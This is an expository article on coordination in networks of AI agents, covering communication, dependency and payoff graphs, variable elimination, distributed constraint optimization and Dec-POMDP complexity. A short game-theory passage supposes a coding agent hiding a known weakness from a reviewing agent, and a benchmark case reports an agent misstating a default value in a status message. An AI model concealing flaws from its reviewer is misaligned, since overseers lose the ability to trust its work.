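# Coordination and shared objectives in networks of AI agents

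## What it means to draw AI agents as a network

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, decides and acts in pursuit of a goal. Most agents now in use combine a language model with some form of memory and tools the model can call, such as web search or a code editor. When several agents work on the same task, or on tasks that affect each other, people commonly draw them as a network. Each agent is a node, and a line between two nodes, called an edge, marks a link between them. Edges stand for different things in different papers, so the drawing is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of link they represent.

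*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiments with a small programming example. A program sorts a list. One developer asks a coding agent to make the sorting ignore upper and lower case. Another developer, who may not know about the first, asks a second agent for an option to sort in descending order. Both requests lead to the same line of code. If that line reads `sorted(names)`, the first agent might replace it with `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and the second with `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Each version does what its developer wanted, but the program can keep only one, so one developer doesn't get the change they asked for. Anyone who has seen both requests could easily write a line that satisfies both, `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`.

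Each developer here is a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The two agents are linked by a dependency, since the right edit for one depends on what the other writes. They may also have a channel, depending on the setup. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach the other, such as a message, a shared notes file, or the code itself if both agents work on the same copy. The trouble in the example arises because there is a dependency but no channel, which leaves joint success, an outcome that satisfies both requests at once, to luck.

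One remedy is an orchestrator, an agent that receives the whole job, splits it, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Mediratta and colleagues object that someone would first have to collect all the requests in one place. A large codebase may serve thousands of principals, and the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Their experiments don't test this objection because they use only pairs of agents. Those pairs, working in parallel, did much worse than a single agent that had both requests.

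### A formal definition

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

where $A = \{a_1, \ldots, a_n\}$ is the set of agents, $E$ the environment they share, $C$ the communication topology (the pattern of links along which information can flow) and $\Omega$ the orchestration policy. Each agent has a reasoning policy, normally a language model, along with a set of possible tool calls, a memory $M_i$ and a decision function $\pi_i$ that picks the next action from the history so far. One step of agent $i$ looks like this:

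$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t})$$

The agent chooses an action $\alpha$ based on its history $h$, the environment returns an observation $o$, and the system appends the pair to the history. When the history becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the system truncates it, so a message the agent has received may well be gone by the time the agent needs it.

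Kim and colleagues write $C$ as a set of ordered pairs. In an "independent" system, each agent has one link, to an aggregator that collects the outputs. In a "centralized" system, the links join an orchestrator to each worker. A "decentralized" system has all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of distinct agents, and a "hybrid" system adds some worker-to-worker links to the centralized pattern. The centralized set lists only links from the orchestrator to the workers, although the workers' findings travel back along the same links. The policy $\Omega$ determines how to combine outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory lasts between rounds, and when to stop. The best pattern depends heavily on the task.

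For the sorting case, $A$ holds the two coding agents, $E$ is the repository with its tools, $C$ is empty and $\Omega$ is whatever procedure merges the two edits. The starting point fits less well, because Kim and colleagues set $h_{i,0} = \{s_0\}$, where the task specification $s_0$ has no index for the agent. Taken literally, this means every agent starts from the same task, but the two developers assign different ones. Adding an index is easy, but the tuple would still not record whose specification each one is or whether the specifications are compatible.

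### Four things an edge can mean

Suppose two more agents join the two programming agents, Case and Order. Order delegates testing the finished function to the third agent, Test, and Case delegates the manual page to the fourth, Docs. Test exchanges messages with both programmers. Docs can send questions to Test, but Test has no link back to Docs, and Case and Order have no link to each other. Test and Docs count as successful once they deliver something, while Case and Order succeed only if their own developer's request works in the final program. The same four agents form four different graphs.

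| What an edge from u to v means | Edges among the four agents |
|---|---|
| u can message v | Case → Test, Test → Case, Order → Test, Test → Order, Docs → Test |
| v's task needs u's output | Case → Test, Order → Test, Case → Docs, Order → Docs |
| the payoffs of u and v turn on each other's actions | Case – Order |
| u may instruct v | Order → Test, Case → Docs |

Only the payoff graph has an edge between Case and Order, the pair about to clash. A manager who drew only the message links or only the task plan would see two programmers working separately with a tester downstream, and would probably find nothing wrong.

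Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define a message edge from u to v as permission for u to address messages to v, and they let the set of edges change from round to round. This definition misses channels that nobody set up as channels. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that extracts graphs from the program code of agent systems. When one agent writes to a shared memory object and another reads from it, the tool draws a path from the writer through the object to the reader. It errs toward drawing too many edges rather than missing one. In the example, Docs has a channel after all if it can open the shared repository and read the new code.

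A log of when each agent acted does not show which tasks depend on which outputs. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) describes a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price goes out of date before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in the right order. The log records that order but not what each step relied on. Zhao therefore grades each dependency edge by the evidence for it, according to whether the log shows the access, extra logging explicitly records it, or the analyst infers it from an assumption. The weakest such assumption is that each step used everything before it.

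Payoff edges come from game theory. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2013) defines a graphical game as an undirected graph with one payoff table per player, where each table covers only the actions of that player and its neighbours. Any game fits this form if one draws an edge between every pair of players, but the graph is useful when most of those edges are missing.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a relation in which a human gives authority to an agent, which can pass part of it on to another agent. The human can attach conditions, such as letting an email agent read a mailbox only from inside the corporate network, or can limit the length of the chain. Authority need not follow the message links. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a team under an orchestrator and a group of peers who critique one another can have the same topology and differ only in who decides.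 *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) likewise separates the message graph from the control graph, which lists the permitted delegations and handoffs. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work, context or instructions to another. If Test writes to Case that a parameter needs a new name, the message is a suggestion because Test has no authority over Case, but the same text could be an order if it did.

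### What one can read off the graph

The matrix $M$ represents the message graph, with senders as rows and receivers as columns, in the order Case, Order, Test, Docs. An entry is 1 where the sender can message the receiver directly.

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&2&0\\ 1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The power $M^t$ records the routes that can carry information in exactly $t$ steps, and *HELENA* (Mao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare topologies. The entry from Case to Order is 0 in $M$ and 1 in $M^2$, so the shortest path is two messages long and runs through Test. If the agents send messages in rounds, Order cannot learn of Case's plan before the end of the second round, so it makes any first-round edit without knowing the plan. Order also receives the plan in Test's words.

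The last column is zero in every positive power of $M$, so no message ever reaches Docs. Yet the task graph has two edges into Docs, because Docs needs the output of both programmers. Docs therefore can't get the information its task requires. Neither graph looks odd alone, so finding this problem requires both.

Docs, which has nothing to report, is the only agent that can reach all the others. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a directed graph with at least one such node as containing a "rooted out-branching", so the example has one.

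Removing Test would leave no links. Graph theorists call a node a cut vertex if removing it disconnects the network, and an orchestrator whose workers have no other links is always one. A direct link between Case and Order would keep the two programmers in touch without Test and shorten their path to a single message.

Finding agents that are stuck waiting for each other requires another graph, which changes while the agents work. *SyncPlan* (2026) keeps an edge from i to j for as long as agent i waits for agent j, so a closed loop is a deadlock. Suppose Test is waiting for Order's code, Case is waiting for Test's report, and Order is about to wait for Case to settle the function's parameters. Before adding an edge from Order to Case, the program checks whether Case can reach Order along existing edges. It can, through Test, so the new edge would close a loop and all three agents would wait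 forever. With K agents, the check takes on the order of K² steps at worst.

*DPBench* (2026) describes two classical ways to prevent such loops when agents compete for shared resources: every agent claims the resources in the same fixed order, or one agent claims them in the reverse of the order the others use. In its own trials with language-model agents, though, the actions looked more like waiting by default than like a circular wait, and a search for loops would not detect that kind of waiting.

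So far this describes what a graph permits, which may differ from what happens. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's reusable template from the graph it uses in a particular run, and both from the trace, which records the run's states, actions, observations and costs. A two-step path in the template means that information could travel along it, but only the trace shows whether it did.

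It is also unclear how much the exact edges matter for predicting failure. Zhao tested this on six collections of agent runs. In three of them, summary measures of the dependency graph improved the prediction compared with a simple model that used only counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. But a rewired graph, with the same number of edges at each step but connected to the wrong earlier steps, predicted failure about as well. The test was narrow because it used only four summary measures, two of which rewiring could not change. It still gives some reason to doubt that a plausible-looking graph has captured the dependencies that matter.

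### Communication without coordination

Kim and colleagues define communication as passing messages between agents, and coordination as strategically directing what the agents do. The two are easy to distinguish when there is an orchestrator, because splitting the task and monitoring progress is coordination, while sending findings back and forth is communication. When peers debate an answer, the same messages are both. For judging results, it helps to define coordination by its outcome, so that agents are coordinated if their actions fit together to produce a good joint result, which can fail to happen however much they communicate.

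*CooperBench* (2026) documents such a failure. Two coding agents had to change the signature of the same function, the line that lists its inputs. One input, an option for case sensitivity, should have been off by default. One agent's code had it off, but the other agent reported in a status message that it was on. Neither checked the other's code, and the discrepancy went unnoticed because they discussed where each would edit but never which values it would use. Their messages did get through, so an edge between them in the message graph would have been accurate. Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that giving their agents a channel recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

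Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages if their designers agreed on a rule beforehand. For example, agents avoid deadlock when they all claim resources in the same fixed order.

### From distributed AI to graph surveys

Researchers were studying such groups decades before language models. Around 1980, those working in distributed artificial intelligence were holding regular workshops on how several programs could solve a problem together when none of them had all the information. The field later distinguished distributed problem solving, where the programs share a goal and the difficulty lies in splitting the work and combining the results, from multi-agent systems, where the programs may have their own goals. The orchestrator's team is an example of distributed problem solving, while the two developers fit the multi-agent category. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace their approach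 to other work in computer science, including the actor model of 1973, in which each component is a closed box that reacts to messages, and Linda, a 1985 system whose programs coordinated through a shared space without naming each other. They add that with language models, the same input can produce different outputs, messages have no guaranteed format, and meaning can drift over several exchanges without any single step looking like a mistake.

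Early language-model frameworks used graphs implicitly, according to *HyperAgent* (2025). MetaGPT arranged its software-writing agents like an assembly line, and ChatDev passed work from design to coding to testing. In 2024, GPTSwarm made the graph explicit and used an algorithm to adjust its edges. Common tools now support such structures. On November 16, 2026, Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked the documentation of LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All four offer a supervisor and adaptive routing as documented features, and developers can build a hierarchy from the components of any of them. By then, Microsoft had archived AutoGen and was directing new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework. The audit did not test how well any of these features work.

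A later survey, *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025), reviews graph techniques for planning, execution, memory and the coordination of several agents, and *LLMs+Graphs* (2026) uses nearly the same four headings. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes building the whole system on graphs. It uses one graph for subtasks and their order, another for who is assigned to, supervises or reviews whom, and a third for who communicates with whom during a run. Yue and colleagues instead combine the different meanings of an edge in a single graph, where an edge can stand for control, data or communication. The case for either scheme rests so far on convenience and on a large number of separate systems. None of the edges just listed is a payoff edge, the only kind that joined Case to Order.

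## How a dependency graph turns one joint decision into many local ones

Agents joined by payoff edges have to choose their actions together, and n agents with k actions each have $k^n$ possible joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million. Twenty agents with ten actions each have $10^{20}$, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

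It doesn't help much to let each agent improve its own choice and hope for the best. Suppose four coding agents each maintain one module of a program, and each must release its module today (action 0) or tomorrow (action 1). Some pairs of modules work best if they come out on the same day, and others if one comes out first. The team's payoff is the sum of four terms:

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

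The numbers below are invented. The first column gives the actions of the two agents in the order in which the term lists them.

| Actions of the pair | $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ | $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ | $Q_3(a_1,a_3)$ | $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

If all four agents plan to release today, the team gets 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 10. Any agent that switches alone lowers the total, to 7, 6, 9 or 6 depending on the agent. Another joint action is worth 13, but three agents have to switch at once to reach it.

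### Variable elimination on four agents

The formula for Q comes from *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001), which uses it to introduce the coordination graph. This graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that appear in the same term, so here it is a square with edges 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 and 3–1.

Their method, variable elimination, removes one agent at a time. Agent 4 goes first. Only $Q_2$ and $Q_4$ involve it, so it can ignore the other two terms. It doesn't know yet what agents 2 and 3 will do, so it works out its best reply to each of the four possibilities and records what that reply is worth:

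$$e_4(a_2,a_3) = \max_{a_4}\,[\,Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)\,]$$

| $a_2, a_3$ | Value if $a_4 = 0$ | Value if $a_4 = 1$ | Message $e_4$ | Agent 4's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 | 1 |

Agent 4 sends the message column to agent 3, keeps the column of replies for later and drops out. The new table $e_4$ depends on both $a_2$ and $a_3$, so agents 2 and 3 now have a link that the original graph lacked. Agent 3 then does the same with the terms that involve it, $Q_3$ and $e_4$:

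| $a_1, a_2$ | Value if $a_3 = 0$ | Value if $a_3 = 1$ | Message $e_3$ | Agent 3's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 | 1 |

Agent 2 adds $Q_1$ to $e_3$. If agent 1 releases today, agent 2 can get 4 + 7 = 11 by releasing today or 1 + 12 = 13 by waiting. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 can get 0 + 7 = 7 by releasing today or 3 + 9 = 12 by waiting. Agent 2 therefore sends agent 1 the message $e_2(0) = 13$ and $e_2(1) = 12$, and agent 1 releases today.

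The agents then choose their actions in the reverse order. Agent 2 looks up its reply to $a_1 = 0$, agent 3 looks up its reply to (0, 1), and agent 4 looks up its reply to (1, 1). Each reply is to wait. The joint action (0, 1, 1, 1) is worth 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 13. Agents 1 and 2 get only 1 from the term they share, although its best entry is 4. If they had maximized that term first by both releasing today, the team could have reached at most 11.

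With four agents, the method saves very little work. It compares 22 candidate values, while a full list has 16 joint actions, but each candidate requires adding at most two numbers instead of four. The saving is much larger for twenty agents in a chain, with two actions each and one payoff table per link. They have 1,048,576 joint actions, but eliminating the agents one at a time from one end takes only 76 table evaluations, four for each of the 19 links. A twenty-first agent would double the number of joint actions but add only four evaluations.

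Guestrin and colleagues extend the method to agents that act over many steps. The terms then also depend on the state of the world and include an estimate of future value. Each agent needs to observe only the parts of the state that appear in its own term. Elimination still finds the exact maximum of the sum, but the sum now approximates the true long-run value, and in general the approximation is not guaranteed to be close. *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, 2002) also lets the links change, so that which agents have to coordinate depends on the current state and the payoff values.

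### Induced width

Eliminating an agent connects all its remaining neighbours to one another, so the graph can become denser as it shrinks. For a given order of elimination, the induced width w is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any agent has when it is eliminated. If each agent has k actions, that agent must fill a table with $k^w$ entries and try k actions for each entry. The induced width is 1 for the chain and 2 for the square. If all twenty agents depend on one another, the first to be eliminated has 19 neighbours. With two actions per agent, its table has 524,288 entries and takes 1,048,576 evaluations to fill, the same number as listing every joint action.

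The elimination order matters a great deal in some graphs, such as a star with one hub and 19 outer agents that depend only on the hub. Eliminating the outer agents first gives a width of 1, while eliminating the hub first makes all 19 outer agents depend on one another. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, note that elimination finds the best joint action in any order and that the order affects only the running time. Finding the fastest order is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case, but the simple rule of removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first usually works well.

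They also measured how quickly the saving disappears as graphs get denser. They generated 3,000 random graphs of 15 agents, with between 8 and 37 edges, and gave each agent five actions, which makes about 30 billion joint actions. The induced width averaged 1.23 in graphs where agents had between one and two neighbours on average, and 6.37 where they had four to five. In the densest graphs, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average. When they gave each agent ten actions instead, the tables exceeded the computer's 2 GB of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent. More memory would help only a little, since each extra unit of width makes the table ten times larger.

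### Distributed constraint optimization

Researchers in constraint programming study nearly the same problem under the name distributed constraint optimization. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define an instance as a tuple

$$P = \langle A, X, D, F, \alpha \rangle$$

where A is a set of agents, X a set of variables, D the list of values each variable can take, F a set of cost functions that each involve a few variables, and α a rule that assigns every variable to the agent that controls it. The agents look for the assignment σ with the lowest total cost:

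$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{f_i \in F} f_i(\sigma_{x^i})$$

Here $\sigma_{x^i}$ stands for the values of only the variables that $f_i$ involves. A special cost marks forbidden combinations, such as two edits that overwrite each other. If each agent controls one variable and no combination is forbidden, this is the coordination graph with costs in place of payoffs.

Each agent usually knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables, and it knows and talks to only its neighbours. The classical version also assumes that all agents cooperate fully and that nothing is random. Even so, finding the best assignment is NP-hard. The algorithms differ mainly in the trade-offs they make, and three of them show the range.

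DPOP (Petcu and Faltings, 2005, *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*) carries out elimination through messages between neighbours. The agents first form a pseudotree, a tree in which any two agents that share a constraint lie on the same branch. Tables of best values travel up from the leaves, and the root's choice then travels down. For the four release agents, the tree could be the line 1–2–4–3 with agent 1 at the top. Agent 3 sends agent 4 a table over $a_4$ and $a_1$, agent 4 sends agent 2 a table over $a_2$ and $a_1$, and agent 2 sends agent 1 two numbers. Agents 2 and 3, which have no link in the original graph, don't need to exchange messages.

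With n agents, only n − 1 tables travel upward, but the size of the largest grows exponentially with the induced width. Petcu and Faltings used 610 messages to schedule 101 meetings, each with eight possible times, among 200 agents. The largest earlier experiment they knew of had 33 agents and 12 meetings. In their experiments, the largest message grew from 512 values with 30 agents to about 262,000 with 200. Many of the biggest tables probably never left a single agent, though, because each agent controlled several variables.

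*An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003) instead keeps memory small, with an algorithm called ADOPT. Its agents also form a tree, but they all pick values at once without waiting for each other. Each agent tells the neighbours below it what it has chosen and receives reports of cost from its children. It keeps a lower bound on the cost of each of its options and switches as soon as another option's bound is lower than the current one's. Agents therefore often abandon a partial solution before they have shown it to be bad, and may have to come back to it. To make the return faster, a parent passes down the cost it already knows to be unavoidable, and each child keeps its current option until the lower bound on that option exceeds the child's share of this cost.

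The search ends when the lower and upper bounds on the total cost meet. Agents can also stop early. If the lower bound is 90 and the upper bound is 95, they have a solution whose total cost is within 5 of the minimum. In the worst case, the number of messages grows exponentially with the number of agents. On four small sensor problems with 16 variables, Petcu and Faltings compared DPOP with results for four improved versions of ADOPT. DPOP needed 18 to 30 messages, and the ADOPT versions needed between about 82 and 1,898. Counting messages favours DPOP because its messages can be much larger, but in these problems the graphs were sparse and the largest tables held only 64 values.

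*Max-plus.* Here each agent i repeatedly sends each neighbour j a short list with one number for every action of j:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big\{ f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \in \Gamma(i)\setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big\} + c_{ij}$$

The term $f_i$ is agent i's own payoff, and $f_{ij}$ is the payoff on the link between i and j. The sum adds the messages i has received from its neighbours other than j, and $c_{ij}$ is a correction that keeps the message values from growing. On a tree, the messages settle after finitely many rounds and give the best joint action. On a graph with loops, the information an agent sends eventually comes back to it and is treated as new. The messages may then never settle, and there is no general guarantee about the result.

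Kok and Vlassis ran max-plus on the same random graphs. In the dense graphs where elimination took 23.8 seconds, 100 rounds of max-plus took about 10 milliseconds. The plain version tended to swing between good and bad joint actions, so they added a step that stored the best one found so far. With this change, max-plus came close to the optimum in all their sets of graphs. But they could measure closeness only where elimination had found the optimum, and they removed the 466 graphs on which elimination ran out of memory. The experiment therefore doesn't show how good the answers were on the hardest cases.

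| Algorithm | Best joint action? | Number of messages | Largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Always | Grows in proportion to the number of agents | Exponential in the induced width |
| ADOPT | Always, or within a chosen distance | Exponential in the number of agents, at worst | Grows in proportion to the number of agents |
| Max-plus | On trees; no general guarantee on loops | Two per link in each round | One number per action |

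Fioretto and colleagues recommend methods like DPOP when agents have plenty of memory or the induced width is small, and search methods like ADOPT otherwise. Some algorithms let one agent collect the problems of several others and solve them together. This is usually faster but less private, because the collecting agent sees costs that only the others knew. A local search called MGM is simpler still. Neighbours compare how much each could gain by changing its own action, and only the one with the largest gain moves. MGM takes little computation and its result never gets worse, but if it started from "everyone releases today", it would stay at 10.

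### When agents have different payoffs

All of this assumes that every agent wants to raise the same total. If agents have their own payoffs, there may be nothing they all want to maximize, so game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. For example, if the four release agents each received the team's total, "everyone releases today" would be an equilibrium.

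Graphical games also reduce table size in this setting. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives the example of agents along a road, each with three actions, where at most four agents affect any one payoff. Each agent's payoff table then has at most $3^4 = 81$ entries, whereas with twenty agents the full table would have about 3.5 billion entries per agent.

The graph's shape again determines how much easier the computation gets. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* includes an algorithm for trees whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and its payoff tables. But a hub's payoff table grows exponentially with its number of neighbours. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) removes this exponential dependence for games in which each payoff is a sum of smaller tables. The method rounds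 probabilities and payoffs to a grid and turns the search into a constraint satisfaction problem. It finds an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. A game can have many equilibria, though, so agents that each compute one separately may still choose actions that don't fit together.

Agents also often decide in sequence, each seeing only part of what came before. A multi-agent influence diagram represents such cases as a graph of the agents' decisions, the chance events and the payoffs. Its arrows show what influences what and what each agent knows when it decides. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, use the diagram to find which decisions an agent has to predict. They call a decision D′ strategically relevant to D if whoever makes D can choose well only by considering the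 rule used to make D′.

Suppose a coding agent wants its change accepted quickly and a reviewing agent wants few bugs. The coder decides how carefully to test, and the reviewer then accepts or rejects the change. If the reviewer can see the change, the tests and everything else the coder knew, it can judge the change without considering how the coder tends to behave. But the coder must predict the reviewer's decision. We can therefore solve two small problems in order, first finding the reviewer's best rule and then the coder's best response to it.

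Now suppose the coder knows of a weakness that the reviewer can't see. A small number of tests might mean that the change is simple or that the coder is hiding something, and the reviewer can't tell which without some idea of how the coder decides. Each decision is relevant to the other, so the two can't be solved separately. Koller and Milch give a graph criterion that finds exactly these relations, and they use it to split a large game into smaller ones that can be solved one after another.

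An equilibrium of the whole game can still depend on an empty threat. The reviewer might plan to reject any change without full documentation, even though it would do better to accept a good one once it arrived. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines subgames within these diagrams, which makes it possible to rule out such plans. It also provides open-source software that computes the equilibria.

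### Where the graph and the payoffs come from

All of these methods require someone to supply the graph and the payoffs first. An algorithm that passes messages along payoff edges can't help Case and Order, the two programmers in the sorting example, if the graph has no edge between them. Payoff tables are also hard to obtain, because a coding agent chooses among all the edits it could write rather than from a short list of actions.

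Agents can learn payoffs from experience. Kok and Vlassis developed methods for this, but they fixed the graph beforehand to suit each problem. Other methods learn the links too, which takes a lot of trial and error. Some learn which language-model agents should communicate with each other, but those links represent channels rather than payoffs.

Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, had a language model propose the links. The agents were small neural networks that moved around a simulated plane. At the start of each episode, a hand-written program described in words what each agent observed. The language model used these descriptions to produce a matrix that gave each pair of agents a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for pairs it predicted would benefit from coordinating. A graph neural network used these numbers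 as weights to mix the agents' observations, and the agents then learned to act by trial and error over two million time steps.

Gupta and colleagues compared their method with five others on four tasks. In Speaker-Listener, only one agent knows the destination, and only the other can move. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination. In Push, several agents have to move an object too heavy for one. In Adversary, a team tries to reach a landmark while an opponent tries to intercept it. The five other methods were independent learners (IQL), two methods that split a team reward among the agents (VDN and QMIX), one with a fixed coordination graph (DCG) and one that learns its graph (DICG). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs. Higher scores are better.

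| Method | Push | Speaker-Listener | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −10.9 ± 0.3 | −27.8 ± 1.1 | −37.0 ± 1.3 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |
| VDN | −13.7 ± 0.4 | −27.9 ± 2.4 | −39.6 ± 1.5 | 15.2 ± 4.5 |
| QMIX | −12.8 ± 0.3 | −18.6 ± 0.8 | −29.9 ± 1.8 | 6.4 ± 4.3 |
| DCG | −8.6 ± 0.5 | −21.2 ± 1.4 | −28.2 ± 0.3 | 38.8 ± 1.3 |
| DICG | −10.2 ± 0.1 | −23.2 ± 3.2 | −35.1 ± 0.1 | 34.3 ± 1.1 |
| Language-model graph | −8.3 ± 0.3 | −16.9 ± 2.4 | −34.4 ± 0.8 | 62.9 ± 8.6 |

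The language-model graph had the best mean in three tasks, but its lead is clear only in Adversary. Its leads in Push and Speaker-Listener are within the spread between runs. In Reference it came third, behind DCG and QMIX, although the paper's text ranks it second. Speaker-Listener and Reference have only two agents each, so the language model has only one possible link to judge.

It is also hard to tell how much the content of the graph mattered in Adversary. The scores above come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best of five small ones that Gupta and colleagues tried. The weakest, with 0.5 billion, did worse than all five other methods in Push and Reference, yet it scored 60.8 in Adversary, almost as much as the best. The right links may be easy to guess in that task, or the gain may come from the way the network mixes observations, in which case almost any matrix would do.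 Running the same network with random or equal weights would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a test. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence of what the much larger models behind today's agent teams could propose.

The agents learned the payoffs during the two million steps, from a reward that each task's designers had already written. The language model supplied none of the payoffs, even where the proposed links helped.

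## What agents can learn and agree on through their channels

Agents that have the right dependency graph and share a payoff can still fail, because each has seen something the others haven't. Suppose two release agents each check one module, and each module independently has a bug half the time. The team wants to release both modules on the same day, today or tomorrow, unless both have bugs. In that case it must release them on different days, because its only repair engineer can fix just one module a day.

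If the agents can't talk, they can agree beforehand that both will release today, regardless of what they find. This is right in three cases out of four, and no other pair of rules does better. To be right when both modules are clean, the agents must choose the same day for a clean module. To be right when only agent 1 finds a bug, agent 1 must choose the day that agent 2 chooses for a clean module. The same holds with the roles reversed. All four choices are then the same day, so the agents are wrong when both find bugs. If agent 1 could send one message telling agent 2 whether it found a bug, the agents could be right every time.

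### Decentralized decision problems

The general form of this problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes it with seven parts:

$$\langle I, S, \vec{A}, T, R, \vec{\Omega}, O \rangle$$

The agents form the set $I$, the possible states of the world form $S$, and $\vec{A}$ contains the actions open to each agent. $T$ gives the probability that a joint action leads from one state to another, and $R$ is the reward. $\vec{\Omega}$ lists what each agent can observe, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. The agents share an objective because there is only one $R$, but each agent must choose its actions based only on its own observations.

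The number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. A three-step plan needs one action at the start, one for each possible first observation, and one for each of the four pairs of observations. That makes seven choices, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ plans and two agents have 16,384 pairs of plans. For five steps, each agent has 31 choices and about 2.1 billion plans, and two agents have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs.

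Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete, even for two fully cooperative agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and any algorithm will probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The results below apply when the number of steps is limited and smaller than the number of states.

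| Who observes what | Name | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent observes the full state | MDP | P-complete |
| One agent observes part of the state | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents each make their own observations | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| Three or more agents whose observations together determine the state | Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |

In the last row, nothing is hidden from the group as a whole, yet the problem is as hard as in the row above.

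The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a very large floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete and valid tiling. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

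Free, instant and perfect communication would remove this source of difficulty. If every agent could send all its observations to the others at every step, they would all have the same information and could follow a plan made for a single agent that controls all their actions. The problem would become a POMDP, or an MDP if the pooled observations determined the state. The number of joint actions would still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

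Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied. This can hold when sending a message carries a penalty, because the agents then also have to work out when a message is worth sending. If the penalty is so high that no agent ever sends one, the original problem remains.

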